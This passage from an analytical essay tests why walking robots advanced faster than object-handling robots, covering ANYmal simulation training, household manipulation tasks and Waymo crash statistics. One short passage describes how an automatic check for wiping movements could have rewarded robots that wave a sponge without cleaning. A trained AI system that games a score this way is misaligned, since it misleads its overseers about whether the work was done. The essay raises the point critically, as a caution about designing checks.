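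Neither group's formula specifies which leg the robot should move when, yet both groups' robots settled on a trot, a common gait among four-legged animals. But some of Rudin and colleagues' robots dragged a leg or held their bodies oddly high until the researchers changed the formula's weights. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to design and tune the scoring for walking, and about a week for getting up after a fall, where safety was harder to express as a formula. So people still had to judge the results by eye, but only a few times, while the program scored well over a hundred million steps.

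### What the simulator makes easy to check

A simulator has to calculate the position and speed of every part of the robot to move it, so scoring a step takes only a little more arithmetic and no perception. The simulator can easily return a fallen robot to its starting position, and thousands of robots can practise at once. Walking in a simulator is therefore resettable, efficient and rewardable, which are Karpathy's three conditions, whereas walking on the real Minitaur met them much less well.

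This kind of check also avoids the circularity that arises with photographs of cats, because a simulator can score walking without containing a method for walking. It needs only the equations for how bodies move, which are far easier to write down than a rule for staying upright. Physicists had worked out most of them by the end of the eighteenth century.

The data explanation does little to explain this case, because ANYmal learned without any recordings of animals or other robots walking. If the 34 days of simulated practice count as data, then every skill with a good simulator has unlimited data, and the data explanation predicts the same thing as the verification thesis.

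Recordings matter more when a robot has to copy particular movements. *SuperMimic* (2026) describes a network that makes a humanoid follow a given motion, and reports tests on 129,514 motions. The network trained for three hours on one GPU and scored higher than SONIC, an earlier system that trained for seven days on 128 GPUs.

The timing supports the verification thesis less well. MuJoCo, a simulator that researchers still use for this work, dates from 2012, so programs could score simulated walking at least seven years before Hwangbo and colleagues' results. By 2018 simulated characters had learned impressive movements, but few controllers trained in simulation had worked on a real robot.

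### From the simulator to the real machine

The motors were one of the main obstacles. ANYmal's motors contain springs, and several layers of hardware and software delay each command. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller in simulation with idealised motors that responded instantly, the real robot could not take a single step without falling. They also spent more than a week tuning a detailed model of the motors by hand, but a controller trained with that model did no better.

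They then recorded over a million measurements from the real motors in less than four minutes, and trained a small network to predict the turning force each motor would produce. Adding this network to the simulator let the robot practise with realistic delays.

The other remedy was to vary the simulation. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, changing the masses of its parts by up to 15% and shifting their centres of mass by up to two centimetres. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed every robot every ten seconds. A network that can handle all these versions is more likely to handle the real robot. Too much variation can make a controller cautious, though, so researchers usually try to make the simulator accurate as well.

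The 2019 controller went straight from the simulator to the real ANYmal and walked for five minutes without a failure. Its average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-built controller, and it used less power. A second network raised the robot's top speed from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers tried, including one almost upside down.

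Training times, which Rudin and colleagues also list for earlier work, changed a great deal over the next two years:

| Year | What the four-legged robot learned | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | To follow speed commands on flat ground | 4 hours |
| 2019 | To get up after a fall | 11 hours |
| 2020 | To cross very uneven ground without sensing it in advance | 12 hours |
| 2021 | To cross difficult ground using measurements of its surface | 120 hours |
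| 2021 | To walk on flat ground, by Rudin and colleagues' method | Under 4 minutes |
| 2021 | To cross slopes, stairs and obstacles, by the same method | Under 20 minutes |

The controller that took 120 hours to train was more robust than the last two, but fast training lets researchers correct a bad formula and try again the same afternoon.

Humanoid robots followed. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the robotics company Figure, describes training a controller on thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical properties. The simulated robots completed years of practice in a few hours, and the controller worked on the real robot without further tuning.

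### Better motors and faster computers

Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, thinks reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, "but the hardware was the enabler". He told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots long before, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever it makes a mistake or hits an obstacle. Kim's electric motors are compliant, meaning they give way under a sudden force as a spring would. They also turn current into force so predictably that the motor can serve as a force sensor.

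ANYmal offers a way to separate the effects of hardware and learning, because the hand-built and learned controllers ran on the same robot. Learning made it faster, more accurate and more efficient, so good motors alone were not enough to get the best performance out of the robot. This doesn't refute Kim, because ANYmal's motors were also compliant, though of a different design, and a stiff robot might not have survived the tests.

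Better motors may also have helped by being easier to simulate accurately. Researchers had described Minitaur's motors with equations, but they needed to train a network to imitate ANYmal's more complicated ones. If the simulated motor behaves like the real one, a high score in simulation is better evidence that the robot will walk. In this respect the hardware explanation supports the verification thesis, because hardware that is easy to simulate makes the automatic check more accurate.

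Computing power mattered mostly for training. The 2019 network has only two small hidden layers, and running it 200 times a second takes about 20 million operations a second. Moravec's figure for a robotics program in 1998 is 500 MIPS, so a robot of that time could probably have run the network. But four hours of training would have taken more than five months on a computer a thousand times slower, and researchers usually need many training runs to get the scoring right.

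### Stairs and doors

In March 2026 Quanta Magazine published two leading roboticists' answers to whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, answered "Not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics after many years, said of Atlas that he didn't think the problem was "totally solved". According to the article, such robots can probably manage particular stairs and doors, but not all of them.

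Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, offered an explanation three months earlier in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025). He showed a video of a robot skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it touched only the ground. A person climbing stairs or picking up a bottle uses sight to keep correcting the movement.

The first half of this explanation accounts for doors better than for stairs, since stairs are also ground. Rudin and colleagues' simulated ANYmal climbed steps of up to 20 centimetres almost every time, and the real robot also climbed and descended stairs. The second half points to the difficulty of perception, which the simulation had hidden. In simulation, the network received the heights of the ground directly, with some random error added. The real robot had to build a map from laser scans, and the map was so poor that the researchers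 limited the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second. Even if a simulator removes perception from the scoring, a real robot still has to perceive the steps of an unfamiliar staircase.

To open a door, a robot must also grip a handle and push against a weight. The contact forces involved are one reason robots are worse at using their hands than at walking.

### Language models as drivers

General-purpose language models can also control robots, but their results depend heavily on how much of the walking they have to do themselves. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models control of the 29 joints of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position. Real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, and models that answered without reasoning first managed less than one, so the researchers paused the simulator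 between commands. Newer models could navigate a four-legged robot through simple surroundings when a separately trained network moved its legs and the model only chose speeds and directions.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test from November. Each model controlled a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

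OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano, an abacus and a task of fitting parts on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

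A program can tell whether a dish is in the rack as easily as whether the robot has reached its goal. The test took place entirely in simulation, so differences between simulation and reality can't explain the gap either. But a task that can be scored hasn't necessarily been trained on, and five practice attempts are very few compared with the millions of steps used to train a walking controller.

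### An old skill with a small solution

Walking is evidence against the evolutionary explanation, because machines learned this very old skill quickly once programs could score their attempts. Defenders of that explanation can reply that engineers supplied the legs, springs and sensors, so training only had to find the controller. The robots also fall short of animals, which cope with stairs, mud and undergrowth without special preparation.

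Still, the controller's small size counts against Moravec's explanation. If hundreds of millions of years of improvement had made walking very hard to reproduce, a network with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers should not have come so close. Natural selection may have produced a good way to walk early, leaving little to improve. If so, the age of a skill is a poor guide to how hard it is to reproduce.

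Moravec's observation that people can't explain their oldest skills holds up better. It explains why engineers spent months writing rules by hand. Hurst told Quanta Magazine that the field is, in many ways, making robots walk before anyone understands how walking works. A simulator made that understanding less necessary, because researchers only had to specify what counts as walking well.

| | Four-legged robots | Humanoids |
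|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | More than 350 million years | Several million years on two legs, though balance is far older |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A simulator, almost free; on a real robot, sensors and people, with a risk of damage | The same, but a simulator needs realistic handles and contact forces to check doors |
| How much training data existed? | No recordings of walking; simulators generated weeks of practice in minutes or hours | None needed for basic walking; large collections of motions for copying particular movements |
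| When did AI reach human level? | No direct comparison; a learned controller beat the best hand-built one on ANYmal in 2019 | Ordinary walking looked human by about 2025; not on arbitrary stairs and doors as of March 2026 |

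## Robots that handle objects

Anyone can see whether a sock is inside out, yet when Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn one in December 2025, the company wrote that nobody had demonstrated the task with a robot before. A walking robot can practise in a simulator that scores every step, but a robot handling real socks has to be judged from camera images, or perhaps by a person watching.

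### Fifteen household tasks

Benjie Holson chose his September 2025 challenges to be just out of reach. Robots could then do a fairly narrow range of tasks with cameras and simple grippers, without a sense of touch or great precision. He looked for everyday tasks that would force engineers to go beyond that, and arranged them in five events:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door | Hold a self-closing door open while going through it |
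| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop | Clean peanut butter off the fingers | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. After the results came in, he cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

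Physical Intelligence used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on recordings of each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings. The company's account describes ten of the fifteen tasks, plus an orange that it doesn't count because the robot used a tool. Scientific American's total of eleven may include the orange.

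On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. If a success counts as 100%, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way. The hardware could not handle the dress shirt or the orange, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said that its robot had peeled one without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

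Holson warned that the same robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video demonstration may show the only success in a hundred attempts, so the 52% figure is more informative than any of the company's clips.

In a sequel, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson set fifteen harder tasks, such as catching a thrown egg, opening a granola bar and putting a cover on a duvet. A robot may take ten times as long as a person, so it has 46 minutes for the duvet. He thinks robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

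### A shortage of recordings

Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox comes from a shortage of data, based partly on a comparison between a model pretrained on robot data and one that wasn't. The model without robot pretraining completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way on average. Both models presumably learned from the same recordings of each task, so the difference in results came from their earlier training. Eight hours of sock recordings were enough only for a model that had already learned much about gripping and pulling.

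That earlier training was much larger. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a closely related model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. Eight hours is less than a thousandth of that. Google DeepMind also found that general training reduces the data needed later. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that one of the company's models can usually learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples.

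Language models still have far more data to learn from than robots do. *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute, day and night, that is about 12.6 trillion words. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI announced one of the larger collections of robot data, 270,000 hours of people and machines handling real objects, which would take about 31 years to watch nonstop.

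Goldberg's comparison is rough because an hour of reading and an hour of robot video contain different kinds of information. It also depends on how machines currently learn. A five-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has had about 25,000 hours of experience, less than a tenth of Generalist's collection, and can handle objects better than any robot. More data would help robots, but a shortage of data can't fully explain why these tasks are easier for people than for robots. Erdil argues that evolution gave brains better ways of learning from experience.

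As a remedy, Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work and letting them collect data on the job.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests of robots trained on them. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor reduced the error by a fixed proportion. The variety of places and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations, and once there were enough demonstrations with one object in one place, more of the same hardly helped. By working with many objects in many places, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two simple tasks.

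Generalist's *GEN-0* (2025) also reports a power law for a general robot model. It measured how well the model predicted a demonstrator's next movement, which is only indirect evidence that a robot will complete its task.

Under a power law, later improvements take far more data than early ones. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that ten times as much data halves the failure rate. Going from 48% failures to under 1% takes six halvings, which requires a million times as much data. Eight hours of recordings would become eight million hours, or about 900 years. Holson reports a similar pattern in practice. He told Scientific American that each step towards handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data, so days of collection turn into weeks or months.

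### Cameras and touch

Holson had assumed that a robot would need to measure force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. They have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, which shows the rubber on the fingers bending as they grip and the knife flexing and crushing the bread. The network can estimate from these images how hard the robot is pressing. Holson said this worked far better than he had expected.

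Three months before those results, Rodney Brooks had argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that training on video leaves out the most important information, touch, which people rely on heavily when they use their hands. He described an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person took a match from a box and lit it. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long. Brooks also argued that speech and image recognition had benefited from decades of work on capturing sound and pictures in a useful form, and that engineers have no comparable tradition for recording touch.

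Brooks's argument is a version of the data explanation, but the missing recordings are of a kind other than video. If he is right, a million more hours of video would still lack much of what a robot needs.

Physical Intelligence's results with the key and the sandwich count against the strongest form of his claim, that tasks involving careful force require touch sensors. They don't refute his prediction about human-level dexterity, since robots that fail almost half the time are far from that level. The match experiment is consistent with both views. The person with numb fingers could still see, much like a robot with only cameras, and did light the match, but slowly. Cameras also can't help when the fingers hide the object or when a hand is feeling for keys in a pocket.

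Some roboticists are trying to record the touch data that Brooks says is missing. In 2025, Fang, Romero and colleagues at MIT described DEXOP, a frame worn on one hand that moves a set of robot fingers through mechanical links. The wearer feels resistance when the robot fingers touch something, and sensors record the contact. The group found that robots learned more from an hour of data collected this way than from an hour collected by steering them remotely.

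Touch sensors are another obstacle. According to Newman, a human hand has about 17,000. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robot fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

### Why a glance does not train a robot

A person watching a robot handle a sock can judge each attempt instantly, but the attempts are slow. If a robot needs one minute to try a task and prepare for the next try, it can make 1,440 attempts a day running nonstop, and a million attempts take almost two years. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots did 34 days of walking in under 20 minutes.

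Someone or something must also restore the scene after each attempt. A sock is unusually convenient, because turning it a second time puts it back as it was. But spreading peanut butter and peeling an orange can't be undone, so every attempt uses up materials and a helper's time.

Replacing the human judge with a program brings back the difficulty that arose with photographs of cats. Sensors in a robot's motors report the position of its arm, so a program can easily tell whether the arm has reached a target, but nothing reports the position of the sock. To judge success, the program must find the sock in a camera image, tell its edge from a fold or a shadow, and recognise which side of the cloth is showing. Programs therefore could not check whether a robot had handled an object correctly until machines could see well.

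Some results are hard for people to judge too, at least from a video. Several of Holson's readers suspected that the robots in the cleaning tasks were only waving the sponge around. An automatic check for wiping movements would have passed those robots, and training based on it would have taught them to wipe without cleaning. Holson responded to his readers by adding a task in which a robot must clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

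Imitation avoids most of these difficulties because the demonstrator has already done the task successfully. Physical Intelligence reached 52% through imitation without any automatic score, so a robot can't need an easy automatic check to learn the basics of a task. The verification thesis could still apply to later progress if robots need such a check to become fast and reliable.

### Adding practice to imitation

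Physical Intelligence had tested this idea a month before its sock result. When a robot only imitates, small errors add up as it drifts into positions that no demonstrator recorded. Amin and colleagues added practice with a method called RECAP:

1. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations and then tries it without help. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
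2. A second network studies all the recordings and learns to predict, from the camera images, how much longer the robot will need to succeed. Researchers call this network a value function.
3. A program compares the predictions before and after each short stretch of movement to find out whether the movement helped.
4. The robot's own network trains on everything, good and bad, with a tag that marks the helpful movements. When the robot goes to work, the network receives the helpful tag and produces movements of that kind.

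The third step uses a quantity called the advantage, measured in seconds. It is the remaining time the value function predicted before the movement, minus the time the movement took, minus the remaining time predicted afterwards. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts that it needs another 60 seconds. If the prediction ten seconds later is 40 seconds, the advantage is 60 − 10 − 40 = 10 seconds. If a sleeve slips instead and the new prediction is 75 seconds, the advantage is 60 − 10 − 75 = −25 seconds.

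A person judges each attempt only once, but the value function uses a modest number of these judgments to score every moment of an attempt. Like the ImageNet labels, it lets a program reuse human checks, but it can also score attempts that no person has seen, whereas each label applies to only one photograph.

On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the robots' throughput and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

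*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar gain with less human help. Its robot learned four tasks from demonstrations and succeeded 43.4% of the time. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see after a movement. This raised its success rate to 75.1%. The robot already succeeded at one task 95% of the time before the second stage, so nearly all the improvement came from the other three, whose average rose from 26.2% to at least 66.8%. An older Physical Intelligence model scored 61.4% on the same four tasks, presumably after learning from demonstrations, so a better starting model can provide some of the same benefit.

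These gains support the verification thesis, because robots that practiced with a score improved beyond what they had learned from demonstrations alone. But in each case the score became useful only after the robot had learned through imitation to succeed some of the time.

### How well can a machine judge?

Google sells access to a model that monitors robots' progress on tasks. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. In one test, the model had to classify each frame of a video by which fifth of the task the robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment when something important happened, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

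Such errors do most harm early in training. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and a robot succeeds in only 10% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, the judge passes nine of the ten successes but also nine of the 90 failures, so half the attempts it rewards are failures. For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the same judge passes 81 successes and only one failure. A mediocre judge can therefore improve a robot that already succeeds often, but it may teach very little to one that usually fails. This is another reason to begin with demonstrations.

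Other groups are developing judges that work across many tasks. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses models of images and text to score robots during practice, and reports that this corrected several kinds of failure on real machines. *RoboJev* (2026) offers an open judge of success. Such judges have a weakness that proof checkers don't share. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026), which *RoboJev* cites, found that they can change their score for the same attempt when someone rewords the instruction.

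The earliest judges of this type that RoboJev cites date from 2023. Until then, robots handling household objects mostly had to rely on people, special sensors or checks built for one task. The verification thesis therefore predicts the order of events fairly well. Machines learned to recognise objects, then to judge pictures of a robot's work, and robots began to improve from those judgments. The data explanation predicts much of the same progress, because the collection of recordings also grew over these years.

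### Hands and legs

In August 2026 robots could outrun the fastest human sprinters but could not reliably do a household's laundry. A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier at the end of the race, and that staff sprayed smoking machines with fire extinguishers. At the same games, according to Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, a robot ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, more than three seconds faster than the men's record.

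If older skills are harder to reproduce, as in the evolutionary explanation, it seems that robots should have mastered handling objects before walking. Grasping hands are tens of millions of years old, far younger than walking, and the oldest known stone tools date from about three million years ago.

Defenders have several possible replies:

- **Selection may matter more than age.** Making and using tools may have been so important to human ancestors that their hands improved unusually fast. This fits Erdil's version of the theory, but his way of measuring selection doesn't help here. Nearly everyone can walk and nearly everyone can turn a sock, so the gap between ordinary people and the best is small for both.
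- **Handling objects combines many old skills.** It uses sight, touch and balance as well as the hand, and all of those are ancient. But crossing rough ground uses all of them too.
- **Walking on two legs is only several million years old.** That makes it about as recent as tool use. It doesn't explain why four-legged robots, whose way of walking is much older, learned so quickly.
- **Robots haven't mastered legs.** A flat track is easy, and humanoids still had trouble with unfamiliar stairs in 2026.

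The last reply is the strongest because it questions whether robots have really mastered walking, the older skill. Even so, robots walk much better than they handle objects, and Moravec's explanation can account for that only if it no longer measures a skill's difficulty by its evolutionary age.

The verification thesis explains the order more directly. To score walking, a simulator needs to calculate how rigid legs press on the ground. It can score sock turning just as easily, since it tracks the position of every part of the simulated cloth. But cloth bends at every point and sticks and slips against the fingers, which is harder to simulate accurately, so success with a simulated sock is weaker evidence of success with a real one. The score takes little time and computation but fails Wei's requirement of low noise.

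In 2019, the year Hwangbo and colleagues' robot learned to walk, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* described a five-fingered hand that had learned in simulation to turn the faces of a cube, a rigid object. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make. The hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time, but it had learned a delicate skill without demonstrations, six years before a robot turned a sock. So robot hands, like walking robots, can learn from simulated practice when the simulator is accurate enough.

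The number of joints also matters. Newman counts roughly two dozen ways the joints of a human hand can bend, compared with twelve joints in ANYmal's four legs. Simple grippers avoid that complexity, which is probably one reason Physical Intelligence's robots did so well with them.

Robots also learned to walk without recorded demonstrations, because they could practice so easily in simulation. Roboticists collect demonstrations for robot hands mainly because they lack an equally good simulator. The shortage of data that Physical Intelligence describes therefore results partly from the difficulty of checking, and the two explanations overlap more here than in most cases.

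### Gemini Robotics 2.5

In July 2026 Google DeepMind showed a humanoid with five-fingered hands tying knots and sealing ziplock bags. Parada wrote that the company was still working towards human-level precision and speed. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* cites DeepMind's own chart, in which the hand sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time and screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time, while a two-fingered gripper succeeded at a precise insertion task 89.6% of the time. eesel AI says the bulb was hard because the hand had to keep it aligned while twisting it. Brooks would expect touch to matter in this kind of task.

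Parada (2026) announced the next version on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reporting gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including using tools, handling soft objects and doing precise work. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

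These increases of 30% to 100% must be relative, since a rise of 100 percentage points would mean going from never succeeding to always succeeding. A task that succeeded 40% of the time, like the ziplock bag in July, would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. The range can't apply to every task, because even a 30% increase would take the gripper's 89.6% success rate above 100%.

Google also tried the model in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order the production line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, which is one failure in 25, compared with one in 200 for the laundry robot that folds white towels. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) lists what Google did not disclose, including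 how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked and how often people had to help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* credits the model with "human-level dexterity", but Google published no comparison between the robots and human workers in the factories.

The factory task fits all the explanations except the evolutionary one. Brackets are rigid and much alike, so a robot needs fewer examples than it would for a drawer of socks. Each bracket also has a correct place in the tray, and a camera can check that placement more easily than a folded shirt. But picking up and placing small objects takes the same evolutionarily old skills in a factory as in a home.

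Google is also automating more of the robots' practice. Gasgoo reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, turns real scenes into simulated training exercises and analyses why robots fail. This could help robots learn to handle objects, with some of the benefit that legged robots got from simulators, provided that the simulated objects behave like real ones.

| | Household tasks | Sorting brackets in a factory |
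|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Grasping is tens of millions of years old; keys and sandwiches are recent | The same grasping skill, with a recent purpose |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A person, usually at a glance but in real time; learned judges since about 2023, with frequent errors | A person or a camera, more easily because the parts are rigid and have fixed places |
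| How much training data existed? | Tens of thousands of hours of general robot demonstrations, then under nine hours for most tasks | General robot training, with simulated exercises based on real scenes |
| When did AI reach human level? | Not by December 2025, with 52% average success; no robot could reliably do a household's laundry by October 2026 | 96% success in November 2026, with no human score for comparison |

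## Self-driving cars and rates of progress in different domains

The robots that sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz failed about once in 25 attempts, which is probably tolerable in a factory. A self-driving car has to be far more reliable, since American drivers in 2013 had about one reported crash for every 526,000 miles. A passenger can judge a single trip immediately, but one safe trip is almost no evidence about whether the car is as safe as a human driver, because nearly all trips with human drivers end safely too.

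### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The standard calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are at least this safe:

1. At the human rate, the chance of a death in any one mile is *F* = 1.09 / 100,000,000, or 0.0000000109.
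2. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is *R* = 1 − *F*. For *n* miles it is *Rⁿ*.
3. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that a car no safer than a human driver would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. So *Rⁿ* = 0.05.
4. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(*R*), which is about 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person dies along the way, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

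More common failures are much cheaper to check, and more demanding questions are much more expensive:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
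| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. The amount of driving needed therefore depends on which failure matters, how rare it is and how small an improvement the test must detect. Wei's list of properties doesn't cover these factors. A trip is quick to judge, many cars can drive at once, and people agree on what a crash is, but each trip gives very little information about a rare failure.

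### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained person ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities by September 2026. In October Waymo dropped its remaining limits on who could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026).

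Waymo publishes its crash record and compares it with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are the rates for all crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
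| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and Waymo was adding about 17 million miles a month, so it probably passed that figure in July. But their figure applies only if there are no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. At the human rate, we would expect roughly three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and there would be one or none about a fifth of the time by luck alone. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

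The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city taxis. The total mileage combines many versions of the software, and miles that an old version drove are evidence about the current one only if later changes have not made it more dangerous.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, partly because the institute checked it independently. Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

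One possible objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half its miles there carried no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that triggered them fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

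The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person who is paying attention. It also doesn't measure how safe Waymo is in snow, which the cities in the comparison rarely get.

### What made driving slow

Eleven years passed between the first road tests and public service in one city. Poor perception is a plausible cause of the delay, since the project began three years before AlexNet. But if perception had been the only obstacle, driverless cars should have spread soon after 2015, when neural networks passed the human score on ImageNet. This argument isn't decisive, because drivers also have to judge distances and predict what other people will do, and ImageNet doesn't test either skill.

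By the mid-2020s, perception was no longer Waymo's main weakness. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was present and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always driving too cautiously. One, for example, stopped on a freeway just past an entrance ramp. A few cases may have involved faulty perception, including one in which the car stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

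Rare events are harder to dismiss. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. In November 2025 a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still would have kept the woman from being dragged, but it kept the teenager pinned. No company will have many recordings of either situation. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison, the project's first 1.3 million miles would have included, on average, about 0.25 crashes with a serious injury.

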